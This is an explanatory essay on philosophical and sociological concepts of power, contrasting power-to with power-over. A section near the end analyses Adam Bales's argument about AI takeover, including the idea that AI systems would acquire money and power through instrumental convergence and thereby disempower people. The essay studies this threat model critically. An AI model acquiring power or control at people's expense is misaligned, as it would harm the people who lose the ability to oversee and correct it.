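# Power to act and power over others: does gaining general capability reduce other people's power?

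## Two meanings of power

In philosophy and the social sciences, the word "power" has two main meanings. Power-to is the capacity to bring things about, such as a surgeon's power to restore someone's sight. Power-over is control over other people, such as an officer's power over the soldiers in a unit. People and groups regularly add to their capacities by earning money, learning trades, and building machines. Whether they can do so without making anyone else less powerful depends a good deal on which meaning a writer intends and on what counts as a loss to the others.

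### Hobbes's two definitions

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined power both ways. In *Leviathan* (1651), a man's power is "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". These means include strength, prudence and eloquence, as well as riches, reputation, friends and luck, which help him acquire more power. This definition makes no reference to rivals. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes started from a similar list, the faculties of body and mind and the riches, office and friendships people gain through them. But he concluded that because one man's power hinders the effects of another's, power is no more than "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) treats the two passages as early statements of rival conceptions that have divided political thought ever since,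 and notes the irony that Hobbes wrote both.

The two definitions give different results when everyone's means double. Suppose Ann and Ben each command 10 units of means (money, tools, hired hands), and both then double to 20. Each becomes twice as powerful by the definition in *Leviathan*, but neither has any power by the definition in the *Elements*, before or after, because neither has more than the other. If Ann instead starts with 10 and Ben with 6, doubling both raises Ann's excess from 4 to 8 measured as a difference, but leaves it at five to three measured as a ratio. Ben gains no power by the *Elements* definition on either measure, even though his means have doubled.

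Now suppose only Ben's wealth doubles, from 6 to 12, while Ann's stays at 10. Ann still has the same means, so by the definition in *Leviathan* she has lost no power, at least as long as Ben's new wealth does not put what she wants out of her reach. By the excess definition, she has lost the lead of 4 she had over Ben.

In a contest, the relevant measure of power is how much it exceeds a rival's. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, imagines two people racing for an apple. The faster one gets it, and the other's speed achieves nothing. If both learn to run twice as fast, the same person gets the apple. Money can work this way too. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, remarks that the power of money is relative to its distribution. If all the bidders at an auction arrive with twice the cash, for example, the painting will probably go to the same bidder at twice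 the price. By contrast, if all the farmers in a district learn to grow twice as much wheat, people have more bread to eat.

Even in the *Elements*, which contains the excess definition, Hobbes mostly uses "power" for a person's faculties, as Field points out. He defines glory and honour by the *excess* of one person's power over another's, which would be an odd phrasing if power already meant the excess. Field finds a larger change in *Leviathan*, where power depends on how much a person can get done among other people. Friends and servants are therefore powers in their own right, and the slow runner may still get the apple by having friends block the fast one or by buying the fruit. Science is only a small power, because few people recognise it. Even a person's "present means" therefore depend in large part on other people's willingness to help, or at least to keep out of the way.

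### Control over people

Twentieth-century social scientists mostly studied power as control. The German sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship will be able to carry out their own will "despite resistance" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the most quoted definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

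The last clause does the work. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, and anyone who took this for power would seem mad. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual course does have power over the drivers. Dahl then puts a number on it, the difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B responds, if A acts) − P(B responds, if A does not act)

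Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M, the measure of power, is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay and mow the lawn and the son goes swimming because he was asked.

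Dahl separates the amount of power from its base, the resources that A can draw on. A president's base includes patronage, the veto and personal charm. A base has no effect until somebody uses it. Money, knowledge and skill belong to the base, so A can have them without having power over B, though they may well give A that power. Dahl also doubts that anyone can add power up into a single figure. A professor can make ten students attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thinks any answer about which has more power would be arbitrary, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability on one scale.

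Weber's and Dahl's definitions differ slightly. A persuasive friend can, without meeting any resistance, get someone to do what they would not otherwise have done. A landowner who fences off a spring over the neighbours' protests has carried out a will despite resistance, but has not gotten them to do anything in particular. Dahl's definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "power over someone". It leaves open whether the control is bad for the person under it, since Jones may be glad to have read the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a narrower word, "domination", for control that is unjust or illegitimate.

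### Capacity to act

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin noted that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able", and concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal". A person alone on an island can have this kind of power. The philosopher Peter Morriss defined power as the capacity to effect outcomes, and *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* adds the condition that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can *voluntarily* determine whether it occurs. This condition distinguishes power from luck, which the political theorist Brian Barry defined as the probability of getting what you want without trying. For example, a voter who always ends up on the winning side may just be lucky enough to share the majority's tastes.

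General capability is the kind of power-to that serves many different goals. In Field's reading of *Leviathan*, a person may want grain in case they decide to farm, or a lawyer in case they have to go to court, but above all they want something that will help with whatever they come to want later. Field argues that, for Hobbes, this is the allegiance of other people. Allegiance is not perfectly general, since a band of lawyers is little help in a street fight, but it comes close. Money, knowledge, technology and skill are other examples of general capability.

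Writers have tended to choose between the two concepts according to their view of society. *Social theory and the problem of power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) cites the psychologist Sik Hung Ng's observation that consensus theorists emphasise power-to, while conflict theorists emphasise power-over. Theorists also dispute which concept is the basic one, and whether power over people is just one kind of power to act.

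Another term, "power-with", refers to what people can do only together. Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on organisations, contrasted it with "power-over" in the 1920s, and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt later described power as the human ability to act in concert. A village that can raise a barn in a day has power-with, though no villager could do it alone. One person's gain in this kind of power need not be anyone else's loss. But a group that cooperates can still control outsiders or its own members. Abizadeh argues that power-with and power-over can each be the basis of the other. For example, strikers who act together can get an employer to pay wages it would not otherwise have paid. Conversely, a general who has power over an army can use it to make the soldiers act together.

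### Ability, ableness and use

Saying what someone "can" do is still ambiguous, so Morriss distinguished *ability* from *ableness*. In his example, poor people have the ability to eat caviar, because their teeth and stomachs are as good as anyone's, but they lack the ableness, because they cannot afford it. *Power to and power over* (Pansardi, 2012) describes ability as covering all the outcomes that people could bring about if certain conditions held, and ableness as covering the narrower set that they can bring about under the conditions that actually hold.

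Other people can take away a person's ableness more easily than their abilities. If a rich diner buys the whole season's caviar, everyone else keeps the same abilities but can no longer eat caviar. Anyone who looks only at abilities will miss this loss. One person's gain can also damage other people's abilities, as when a factory's smoke ruins its neighbours' lungs.

Whether people use a power is a separate matter, and Pansardi warns against confusing the two distinctions. A millionaire who dislikes caviar has both the ability and the ableness to eat it, but never will. The British theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that talk of power-to obscures the conflict that makes power worth studying. He later came to see power as a potential that may never be realized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Dahl among those who define power by its exercise, but his formula does not seem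 to require this. It compares what Jones would do given the threat with what Jones would do without it, and that difference can be 0.98 even if the professor never makes the threat. Arendt is harder to place, since she also held that power vanishes the moment people disperse.

### What the question asks

The claim that one party's gain in power-to reduces the power of others comes in three strengths.

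- **By meaning.** To call one party more powerful just is to call another less so, in the way that Ann cannot become taller than Ben without Ben becoming shorter than Ann. If power is an excess, this is true of any two rivals. If power is present means, it is not.
- **Always, in practice.** The words leave room for a costless gain, but in the world as it is every gain costs somebody something, perhaps because people are forever after the same scarce goods. A single genuine exception would refute this.
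- **Under certain conditions.** Some gains cost others power and some do not, and the work lies in finding out what separates them.

A form of power has a *dual nature* if one party always disempowers another by gaining it. Power-to would have a dual nature if either of the two stronger claims were true. The philosopher Adam Bales's argument about AI takeover depends on whether power has a dual nature.

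"The power of others" can also mean different things: what they can do, their share of the total, or their freedom from control. One of these can fall while the others don't. Suppose two farmers can each plough 10 acres in a season, and then one buys a tractor and can plough 30. The other can still plough 10, and nobody controls her, but her share of their combined capacity has fallen from a half to a quarter.

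Suppose next that the owner hires the tractor out to her on slack days, so that she can plough 20 acres while he still ploughs 30. She can do twice what she could before, and her share has recovered to two fifths. But if she now relies on the tractor, he can get her to sell him her grain at a low price by threatening to stop hiring it out. Suppose instead that he uses the tractor to plough up common land where she grew half her crop. Then she can work only 5 acres and her share falls to a seventh, but he still has no particular leverage over her.

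If one party's share of power rises, the combined share of the others must fall. This rule doesn't apply to the number of acres the neighbour can plough or to her freedom from his threats. "Disempowerment" is ambiguous in a similar way, since it can mean a loss of power-to or subjection to domination. The neighbour has gained power-to by hiring the tractor, but she is also under his domination if his use of the threat is illegitimate.

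## Is power over others a kind of power to act?

Most theorists count power-over as a kind of power-to, because getting another person to do something is one of the outcomes an agent may be able to bring about. They disagree about whether people who live among others can have power-to only by having power over some of them.

The converse claim, that nobody in a society can gain power-to without gaining power over someone, would supply half of an argument that power-to has a dual nature. The other half is the claim that gaining power over a person always disempowers that person. If both were true, every gain in capability would disempower somebody, and a carpenter who learned to slate a roof would make someone else less powerful. The conclusion needs both claims, so someone who thinks that power-to and power-over always come together can still deny that anybody is disempowered as a result.

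### Means and by-products

In *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), Keith Dowding distinguished outcome power from social power. Outcome power is an actor's ability to bring about, or help bring about, outcomes. Social power is the ability to do this by deliberately changing other people's incentive structure, meaning the costs and benefits they face when they choose. Threats, offers, commands and information can all change it. Social power is therefore a kind of outcome power.

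Suppose a baker opens a shop in a small town that already has a bakery. The existing baker now has to think about cutting his prices or closing, but this is a by-product of her selling bread. If she instead sells at a loss until he closes, so that she can raise her prices afterwards, she is using the change in his incentives to get what she wants. She uses outcome power in both cases, but social power over him only in the second.

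Dowding's distinction allows for power-to that is not power-over, but it does not separate harmless gains from harmful ones, since the older baker may lose his trade either way. Dowding also discusses Gary, Indiana, where a law against the pollution from U.S. Steel was slow to reach the political agenda. He attributes the delay to the difficulty of organising many residents when each could leave the effort to the rest, and he calls the company "systematically lucky" rather than powerful. If he is right, the residents could not protect their air even though nobody was deliberately controlling them.

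### Pansardi's argument from interdependence

Pamela Pansardi, a political scientist at the University of Pavia, thinks Dowding's boundary disappears once people live together. In *Power to and power over*, she gives the example of Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, who can build a house if he is strong and skilful enough and finds the timber. Because nobody is there to help or hinder him, he has an ability rather than a power in the social sense.

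Then Friday arrives. Crusoe is as strong as before, but Friday could drive him off the site or carry away the timber. Crusoe's ability to build now partly depends on whether Friday helps him, leaves him alone or gives in if they clash.

John, who wants to build a house in England, depends on many more people. He needs land that the law recognises as his, neighbours who keep off it, and a merchant who will sell him bricks. He gives some of these people a reason to do what he needs by paying them, and the law gives others a reason to leave him alone. Pansardi cites the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed legal rights as relations between people, so that one person's claim is another's duty.

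The Prime Minister has the power to dissolve Parliament only because members of Parliament and officials will behave differently once it is dissolved, including those who would have preferred to carry on. This sounds like pure power-to because the phrase "power to dissolve Parliament" mentions an outcome but not the people subject to the power.

Pansardi concludes that power-to and power-over "refer to the same social facts" (quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*). In her view, both consist in changing someone's incentives and obtaining an outcome, so they are two aspects of one concept, social power. She drops Morriss's term "ableness" because, on her account, it means the same as "power".

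Pansardi finds further support in a definition that Dowding took from Barry. It equates power with the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. Since the definition varies what others want, she reasons, outcome power must be a capacity to override their preferences, which makes it social power. This does not seem to follow, because someone can succeed whatever others prefer without overriding their preferences. For example, a woman in a remote cottage can hum a tune whatever her neighbours prefer, because they are out of earshot.

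### Morriss's reply

Peter Morriss accepts that people depend on one another but denies that this changes the concept of power. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi* (2012), he calls her point substantive rather than conceptual. In his view, it is an important point about how people in England come to have houses, but not about what "power" means. Similarly, almost everything a Londoner eats has passed through a shop, but "food" does not mean something bought in a shop.

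Morriss notes that Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday* (1975) anticipated Pansardi's point. Friday goes home and reports that the English, in their cold country, can live indoors only if they can pay someone for a place, because the lords own the land. His people find this ridiculous. But their reaction fits Morriss's view rather well, because they already know what it is to be able to build a hut, and the news about landlords surprises them.

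Pansardi answered that a relational reading of "power" best captures how social and political theorists use the word. That may be true, but it is too weak to show that power has a dual nature. If "power to" meant "power over others", there could be no example of one without the other. Yet a child who learns to whistle seems to gain a power to act without gaining power over anyone, and that one example is enough to separate the two, even if they tend to go together in societies like England.

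Battegazzorre (2017), in *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate*, judged the exchange inconclusive and looked for a position in between. He points out that Morriss's concept of power-to includes every instance of power-over, so the two concepts do not compete. He also distinguishes a relation, such as "Smith has power over Jones", from a relationship, which consists of all the dealings between two colleagues or friends. Smith may have power over Jones in one matter and Jones over Smith in another, so we cannot infer from one relation who is more powerful in the relationship.

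Later writers have mostly kept the terms separate. Pansardi and Bindi (2021), in *The new concepts of power*, found that writers now use power-over, power-to and power-with as three freestanding concepts, no longer as competing accounts of one thing. Morriss and Pansardi have since written a handbook chapter together, *Power* (2024), which covers power-to, power-over, domination and being in another's power.

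### With whom, and despite whom

Arash Abizadeh agrees with Pansardi that people's powers are interdependent. Even the power to lift boulders, he writes in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), depends in a social setting partly on others not being disposed to stop the lifter, perhaps because of property rules. But it does not follow that the lifter has power over those people. The lifter may have done nothing to make them stand aside, and may be unable to get them to do anything else.

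In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh proposed that every statement about an agent's social power has four places to fill:

V has a capacity to effect a type of outcome, O, with help from some agents, X, and despite resistance from others, Y.

The capacity also depends on a structural context, meaning the rules, norms and expectations that other people maintain. Suppose Maria wants a footbridge over a stream. She can get one built, despite a miller's objections, because two carpenters will help her and the parish by-laws allow footbridges. She may lose this ability if the carpenters leave, the miller wins over the parish council or the by-laws change, even though she is as skilled and determined as before.

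For Abizadeh, an agent who causes an outcome "effects" it only if the agent favours the outcome and favouring it helps explain the action. A man who takes out his wallet to give alms, and is robbed because a thief sees it, has helped to cause the robbery without exercising any power.

Allowing for assistance matters because people often have power only jointly. In one of Abizadeh's cases, three assassins push a car over a cliff with the victim in the boot, when any two of them would have been enough but one would not. By the reasoning in Dahl's formula, each assassin makes no difference, since the car would have gone over without him. Abizadeh counts each as a partial cause with some degree of power-with, and makes the same objection to Dahl's account of power over people. If any two of three customers could get a shopkeeper to open on Sundays by asking, and all three ask, it would be odd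 to conclude that none of them had influenced her.

Abizadeh thinks the tradition descending from Weber has confused power over others with power despite resistance. Someone has power over another person when they can get that person to do or undergo something, and power despite another person when they can bring about an outcome that person opposes. The persuasive friend has power over someone without meeting resistance, while Maria builds her bridge despite the miller's opposition without getting him to do anything. A writer who merges the two will tend to see a defeated opponent wherever one person influences another, and will then find it natural to think that one side's power is the other side's loss.

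Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objected that this grammar makes all agential power social. Crusoe, alone on his island, can build a hut with nobody to help or resist him, so he seems to fit the pattern with the places for helpers and resisters left empty. Kolodny proposed instead to define V's social power as a capacity to bring about O, with help from X, in a way that *affects* certain other people, the "patients" Y. This definition leaves out resistance. It also excludes Crusoe's hut-building, which affects nobody. A doctor who can cure a village with the help of two nurses does have social power, and the people she affects are better off for it.

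Abizadeh's later work also suggests that some power over others is not strictly a power to *act*. He imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and kill a troublesome police officer without telling him. The godfather has done nothing, but what his men do depends on what he would want. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power. An agent has it only if the outcomes would change to match changes in the agent's preferences. You have no such power over a neighbour who happens to splash water on your parched garden and would have done so whatever you wanted.

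This test lets us reconsider Dowding's case of Gary. If the town would have passed a clean-air law as soon as U.S. Steel favoured one, the company had power there, even if it never threatened anybody. If the law would have stalled regardless, Dowding's word "luck" fits better. The test also applies to an example that Battegazzorre takes from the sociologist Dennis Wrong, in which a man with paranoid delusions stays indoors because he fears his neighbours. The neighbours have no power over him, since he would stay in even if they all wanted him to come out.

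### The brick seller

John's purchase of bricks is a good test of whether power-over disempowers, because Pansardi's description of it is plausible. The seller has no intention of giving John a load of bricks until John offers £400 for it. John has deliberately changed the seller's incentives to get an outcome, which is what Dowding means by social power. John also has power over the seller by Dahl's formula, because payment makes delivery far more likely. Baldwin argues in *Power and Social Exchange* that conventional power concepts can describe all exchange relationships without distorting the common-sense notions behind them.

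Morriss would resist even this much. He observes that a professional car dealer has a price below which he will not sell. A buyer who pays that price uses an incentive that already existed, whereas a highway robber creates a new one, and a skilled haggler may fall somewhere in between. Morriss also sees a problem with adding these powers together. Someone with the money for one car can buy B's car or C's car, but not both. Describing this as "power over B and power over C" makes it sound like twice as much power as "the power to buy one car", which is the exact description.

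Even if we grant that John has power over the seller, his offer removes none of the seller's options. If the load is worth £300 to the seller in the yard, he can refuse and keep his bricks, or accept and come out £100 ahead, which lets him do more than he could before. John's earlier gain in capability removed no options either. When he inherited the £400, he acquired power, in Pansardi's sense, over every brick seller in the county, and each of them gained a possible customer.

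The seller also has power over John, since the seller gets him to part with £400 that he would otherwise have kept. Battegazzorre defends the idea of an "exchange of powers" in such dealings. If being under someone's power in this sense were enough for disempowerment, John and the seller would have disempowered each other through a trade they both wanted.

In every relation of power, Battegazzorre stresses, the person receiving a command decides whether to comply. He recalls the Latin formula *coactus volui sed volui*, "I was forced, but I willed it". A traveller who hands his purse to a robber has chosen to do so, just as the seller has chosen to sell his bricks. The seller is protected by being able to refuse and keep his bricks, not by his willingness to sell. But the traveller can no longer refuse and walk on unhurt with his purse, as he could have done a minute earlier.

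With different facts, the seller can also lose. Suppose John becomes a large builder, buys up the seller's other customers, and then makes a final offer of £310 a load. The seller still gains £10 by accepting, but he can no longer sell elsewhere for £400. John can also make him do other things by threatening to stop buying. John has power over the seller in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether the seller has lost anything.

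Pansardi does not claim that he must have. She has argued elsewhere that exercising power over others need not make them less free, and can sometimes make them freer. In *Democracy, Domination and the Distribution of Power* she separates power from domination and considers an ideal of democracy that would rule out severe inequalities of power without requiring perfect equality.

### Where a gain comes from

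Pansardi's view implies that people in a society cannot become more capable without changing their relations with others, but it does not imply that the others lose by it. It would show that power-to has a dual nature only if a separate argument established that power-over always disempowers, and the first sale of bricks counts against any such argument. Dowding and Morriss allow gains that involve no power-over, but these gains can still harm others, as the case of the older baker shows. On Kolodny's definition, a gain in social power always means a greater capacity to affect somebody, but the effect may be good, such as curing an illness.

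Abizadeh's grammar allows a more exact answer because it separates the ways someone can become more powerful. If Maria's capacity grows because more carpenters are willing to help her, the miller may be no less able to object than before. If it grows because she can now overcome his resistance, he may have lost some power, depending on what power he had before.

Suppose he could veto any footbridge, and a court abolishes the veto. Maria can now build one despite his resistance, so he has lost the power to stop her, and her gain and his loss are the same event. Now suppose he never had a veto, and the stream had no bridge only because nobody in the parish knew how to build one. If Maria learns how, she can again build despite his resistance. He may be just as unhappy about the view, but he has not lost the power to prevent a bridge, because he never had it. He had only been lucky, in Barry's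 sense of getting what he wanted without trying.

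## Does one party's gain always mean another's loss?

If power has a dual nature, every gain in power disempowers somebody, so the miller must lose something whenever Maria gains power, whether or not he ever had a veto. Adam Bales examined this idea in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) because it leads quickly to an alarming conclusion about artificial intelligence. If the idea is right and AI systems come to hold a great deal of power, people have reason to worry however the systems gained it and whatever they do with it.

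### A short argument and its flaw

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Any party that gains power disempowers another.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore AI systems will disempower others, probably including people.

The conclusion includes the word "probably" because the losers could in principle be animals or aliens. Bales thinks people would likely be among the losers if AI systems gained power and others lost it, both on a large scale, but he objects to the word "power".

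Writers who expect AI systems to gain power mostly rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Money and energy technology help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire them. This is a thesis about power-to. The claim that gaining power disempowers others is most plausible for power-over. With the two meanings written in, the argument becomes:

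1. Any party that gains power-over disempowers another.
2. AI systems will gain power-to.
3. Therefore AI systems will disempower others.

This is invalid. By the same reasoning, because an invader disempowers the people he conquers, a girl who learns to swim must disempower somebody.

If "power" has one meaning throughout, the argument is valid, but one of its premises is false or unsupported. If it always means power-over, we need evidence that AI systems will control people, and instrumental convergence alone does not provide it. If it always means power-to, the premise that any party that gains power disempowers another is false. Bales's counterexample is a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. She becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can her patients, who are now well enough to work, travel and bring up their children.

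Bales concludes that anyone who predicts human disempowerment has to show either that AI systems would dominate people or that they would disempower people by acquiring or using power-to, but he does not infer that people are safe.

### Why Bales avoids "zero-sum"

Most writers on this question ask whether power is "zero-sum". Bales prefers "dual nature", which requires only that when one party gains power, another loses something. "Zero-sum" could mean that one party gains the very thing another loses. But when a landlord gains control over how his tenants vote, he gains votes and they lose their independence, which is not obviously the same thing. "Zero-sum" could also mean that the gains and losses add up to zero, which requires measuring both in a common unit.

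The claim that every gain comes with a loss is weaker than the claim that gains and losses always cancel out. If they always cancelled out, every gain would come with a loss, so a single gain without any loss refutes both claims.

The reverse does not hold, because one party's gain can mean another's loss even when their gains in power-over do not add up to zero. Suppose two clerks each find compromising letters about the other, and each can now make the other do his work. Both have gained power-over, but each has also come under the other's illegitimate control, as he must if domination has a dual nature.

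### Coaches and doctors

Bales concludes that power-over has a dual nature and power-to does not, but an example from earlier in his paper supports a narrower claim. In the example, taken from the philosopher Amy Allen's article *Rethinking Power* (1998), an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays in which position. The players do things they would not otherwise do, so the coach has power over them by Dahl's definition. But they have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and further their careers. As Bales says, it would be wrong to say the coach disempowers them.

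Only illegitimate power-over, or domination, still has a dual nature, as Bales himself says elsewhere in the paper. This is because he counts being dominated as a form of disempowerment. He accepts that some readers will deny that illegitimate power disempowers anyone merely by existing, and he invites them to ignore what he says about domination. The corrected premise therefore follows from a definition, and it does not show how often those who gain power will dominate others.

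Whether power-over amounts to domination depends on what makes it legitimate. Bales leaves this mostly open, but he discusses two tests he finds in Allen's work, which can give different answers. On the stricter test, power-over is domination unless its holder uses it *for* the benefit of the people under it. On the other, it is enough that they do benefit. Imagine a second coach who drives his players just as hard, purely to earn himself a better contract, and whose players improve just as much. He dominates his players on the stricter test but not on the other. Bales favours the stricter test, so on his view the second coach disempowers his players in one sense while adding to their power-to. He would weigh the harm of domination against the benefits.

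Jones is subject to power by Dahl's definition, but he doesn't necessarily lose by it, since he may be glad to have read the book. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) traces the idea that power over people involves a loss for them to the research methods of the 1960s. To find out whether A had power over B, political scientists had to know what B would otherwise have done, and they assumed that B would have followed his own preferences or interests. They therefore looked for power in open contests, where one side wins and the other loses.

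Steven Lukes went further in 1974 and defined exercising power over people as affecting them in ways contrary to their interests. In 2005 he replaced this with a neutral definition, covering both good and bad effects, and used "domination" for the harmful kind. Read suggests a reason for the change. Oppressed people who resist must themselves exercise power over their oppressors and, to some extent, over one another. If all power harmed the people under it, resistance could only change who dominates.

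John and the brick seller had power over each other, and Baldwin noted that two such powers can grow at the same time. Suppose two village doctors agree to cover for each other's holidays. Before the agreement, a request from either doctor raised the chance that the other would help from 5% to 20%. Now it raises the chance from 5% to 95%. Dahl's measure, M, has therefore risen from 0.15 to 0.90 for each doctor. Both have taken on an obligation, but both can now count on being able to go away for a fortnight.

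### The researcher's growing share

Someone might object that the cancer researcher does disempower others, because her new wealth reduces their share of the total. Suppose ten people each have 10 units of means, and one of them discovers the cure. She ends up with 40 units, and the other nine, who are healthier and can earn more, end up with 12 each. The nine's combined share of the total falls from 90 per cent to 73 per cent.

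The cure increased the nine people's absolute power but reduced their relative power. A gain in relative power for one person is always a loss for others, as it was with the two farmers' shares. Her share would rise at the others' expense even if their capacities grew tenfold, as long as hers grew faster. If a fall in share counts as disempowerment, then the cure disempowered nine people who can all do more than they could before.

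Relative power matters most where people compete. Robert Gilpin, an American international relations scholar of the Realist school, wrote in 1975 that power is always relative, so one state gains it only if another loses it, even while both grow richer. This is easiest to see in war, where Hobbes's idea of power as an excess over another's fits well. Suppose two neighbouring states have 10 divisions each, then one builds up to 40 and the other to 12. The weaker state has more soldiers than before, but its fall in relative power may leave it unable to hold a border that it used to hold.

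Read accepts that war has this logic, but says we can extend it to political power in general only by assuming that a party's power in peacetime depends on its chances in some future violent conflict. The same kind of loss can also occur without violence, when people want the same scarce thing. If the researcher can outbid everyone for the only house on the lake, a neighbour who could have bought it last year has lost an ableness, despite being richer and healthier.

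A real cure would probably have other losers, such as the makers of older cancer drugs. The researcher might also gain power over her patients. If she holds the patent, she can get them to pay a high price, and this may be domination if they cannot get the drug from anyone else. But a patient who refuses to pay is no sicker than before the discovery, so she has gained power over him without reducing his power to act.

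None of this shows that power-to has a dual nature by definition. Bales says only that the researcher's gain does not *require* anyone else to lose, and we can consistently imagine that she spends her money on things nobody else wanted. The claim that every gain in practice makes someone else lose something is harder to refute with this example, because refuting it takes a real case in which nobody loses. A child learning to whistle is more likely to be such a case, but whistling is not a general capability. Money and technology serve so many goals that their owners are much more likely to compete with someone.

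### Mills, Parsons and the bank

The idea that the total amount of power is fixed is much older than game theory. Read cites the historian Benedict Anderson, who found it in traditional Javanese thought, which held that a ruler could concentrate power in one place only by reducing it elsewhere, because the amount in the universe was constant. The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, believed the same of both power and wealth, and argued that nations enriched themselves by impoverishing their trading partners. Gilpin agreed with them about power but not about wealth.

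In sociology, the dispute began with *The Power Elite* (1956), in which C. Wright Mills argued that real power in the United States was passing to a small, privileged and irresponsible class. Talcott Parsons reviewed the book in *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957). He disputed some of Mills's facts and also thought Mills had the wrong concept of power. According to Parsons, Mills treated power as "zero-sum", a way for one group to get what it wants by preventing another from getting what it wants. Read thinks Parsons was mainly responsible for bringing the term "zero-sum" into the literature on power.

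Parsons compared power to wealth. If one person owns a sum of money, another person cannot own it too, but an economist who studied only who owned what would miss how people produce wealth. Parsons thought societies have to produce power too, which he understood as a society's capacity to mobilise its resources for publicly agreed goals.

*On the Concept of Political Power* (1963) uses bank credit to develop the comparison. Suppose depositors put $1,000 into a bank, and the bank lends $900 of it to a builder. The depositors can still write cheques for $1,000 and the builder can spend $900, so together they have $1,900 of spending power, although the bank took in only $1,000 in cash. This works as long as the depositors do not all want their money back at once.

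Parsons thought that citizens similarly extend credit to a government. They accept new obligations to obey its laws and support its policies because they expect it to use the added power for goals they share. Their leaders can then do things that no one could do before. His main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. Coercion plays a supporting role, since a bank can sue to recover a loan and a state can punish people who break the law.

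The total amount of power can also shrink. Parsons saw the anti-communist accusations of the McCarthy years as the political counterpart of a run on a bank, because they destroyed the trust that legitimate power depends on. When politics is purely routine and nobody makes new commitments, the total stays the same, so one party can gain only at another's expense. Parsons could therefore treat zero-sum power as a special case of his own theory.

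The comparison makes it plausible that a society's total power can grow, but it does not show who gets the increase. In the banking example, the depositors and the builder each have a balance they can draw on. Parsons never says who holds the political equivalent. Read likens him to an economist who can track a country's total output but says nothing about a typical household's income.

Mills could therefore have been right about America even if Parsons was right that the total amount of power in a society isn't fixed. Suppose the total rises from 100 units to 150, while the elite's power rises from 40 to 100. Everyone else's combined power then falls from 60 to 50.

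Some writers doubt that it makes sense to speak of amounts of power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Iris Marion Young criticised feminists who treat power as a resource to be shared out more fairly. She argued that power is a relation, not something people can possess. If she was right, there may be no total amount of power for Mills and Parsons to disagree about. We could still ask Bales's question, whether one person's gain disempowers another, because answering it doesn't require a total.

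### Giddens and Mann

In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that Parsons's treatment of power was at least as partisan as the view it was meant to replace. He thought Parsons had either dismissed most of the main points at issue as unimportant or ignored them.

In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens criticised other theorists for keeping a zero-sum conception of power and wrote that power enables people as well as constraining them. Read considers this true but too general, since even a slaveholder's power enables slaves to accomplish certain tasks while severely constraining them. We still need to know whether a given form of power increases or reduces what the people under it can do.

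Read finds a more specific answer in a 2010 article by the sociologist Mark Haugaard. A party that loses a fair election loses office to its rival but can compete again, whereas a faction that loses a violent struggle may be shut out for good. Haugaard concludes that democratic rules increase the total power in the system, because they preserve the losers' capacity to act. Read notes that this depends on the losers having a real chance next time. A minority that loses every election has the same formal rights as everyone else but may gain very little from them.

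In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the historical sociologist Michael Mann treated power as both distributive and collective, building on a contrast that the reference entry *collective and distributive power* traces to Parsons's essay on Mills. Distributive power is A's power over B. The total is fixed, so one can gain only if the other loses. Collective power is power that A and B have together, and they can increase it by cooperating.

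These definitions don't cover Allen's coach, who has power over the players without reducing theirs. They also allow cooperation to produce joint power over a third party as well as over nature, and the third party may lose a great deal. In Read's interpretation of Machiavelli, the Senate and the people of Rome could both gain power, but only by conquering someone else. Draining a marsh together might have increased their power at nobody's expense.

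Cooperation can also harm its participants. Mann gave a speculative account of how the first states arose around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. These states could organise labour and armies on a new scale, so collective power grew enormously. But in his account they also caged ordinary people, tying them to particular territories and social relationships that they could no longer escape. Read points out that power grew here in exactly the sense Parsons had in mind, yet most of the people involved were probably worse off.

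In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, the sociologist William Domhoff (2012) builds on Mills and Mann to argue that collective power came first in human history and distributive power much later. If so, people gained power by cooperating long before it was common for some of them to hold power over the rest.

### Possible in principle

Morriss wrote that power is never constant-sum in itself, although sometimes one person can gain it only if another loses it. Read had defended a similar view in his doctoral dissertation, *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988). He argued that everyone's power can in principle increase if power means the capacity to carry out one's intentions and not just control over others. He also saw that this could be logically coherent but impossible in practice, because people may need the same scarce things or have conflicting aims, and some mainly want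 to stand above others.

One party's lack of power does not show that another party has taken it. Dowding calls the mistaken inference the "blame fallacy", and he attributed the delay in Gary to the residents' difficulty in organising.

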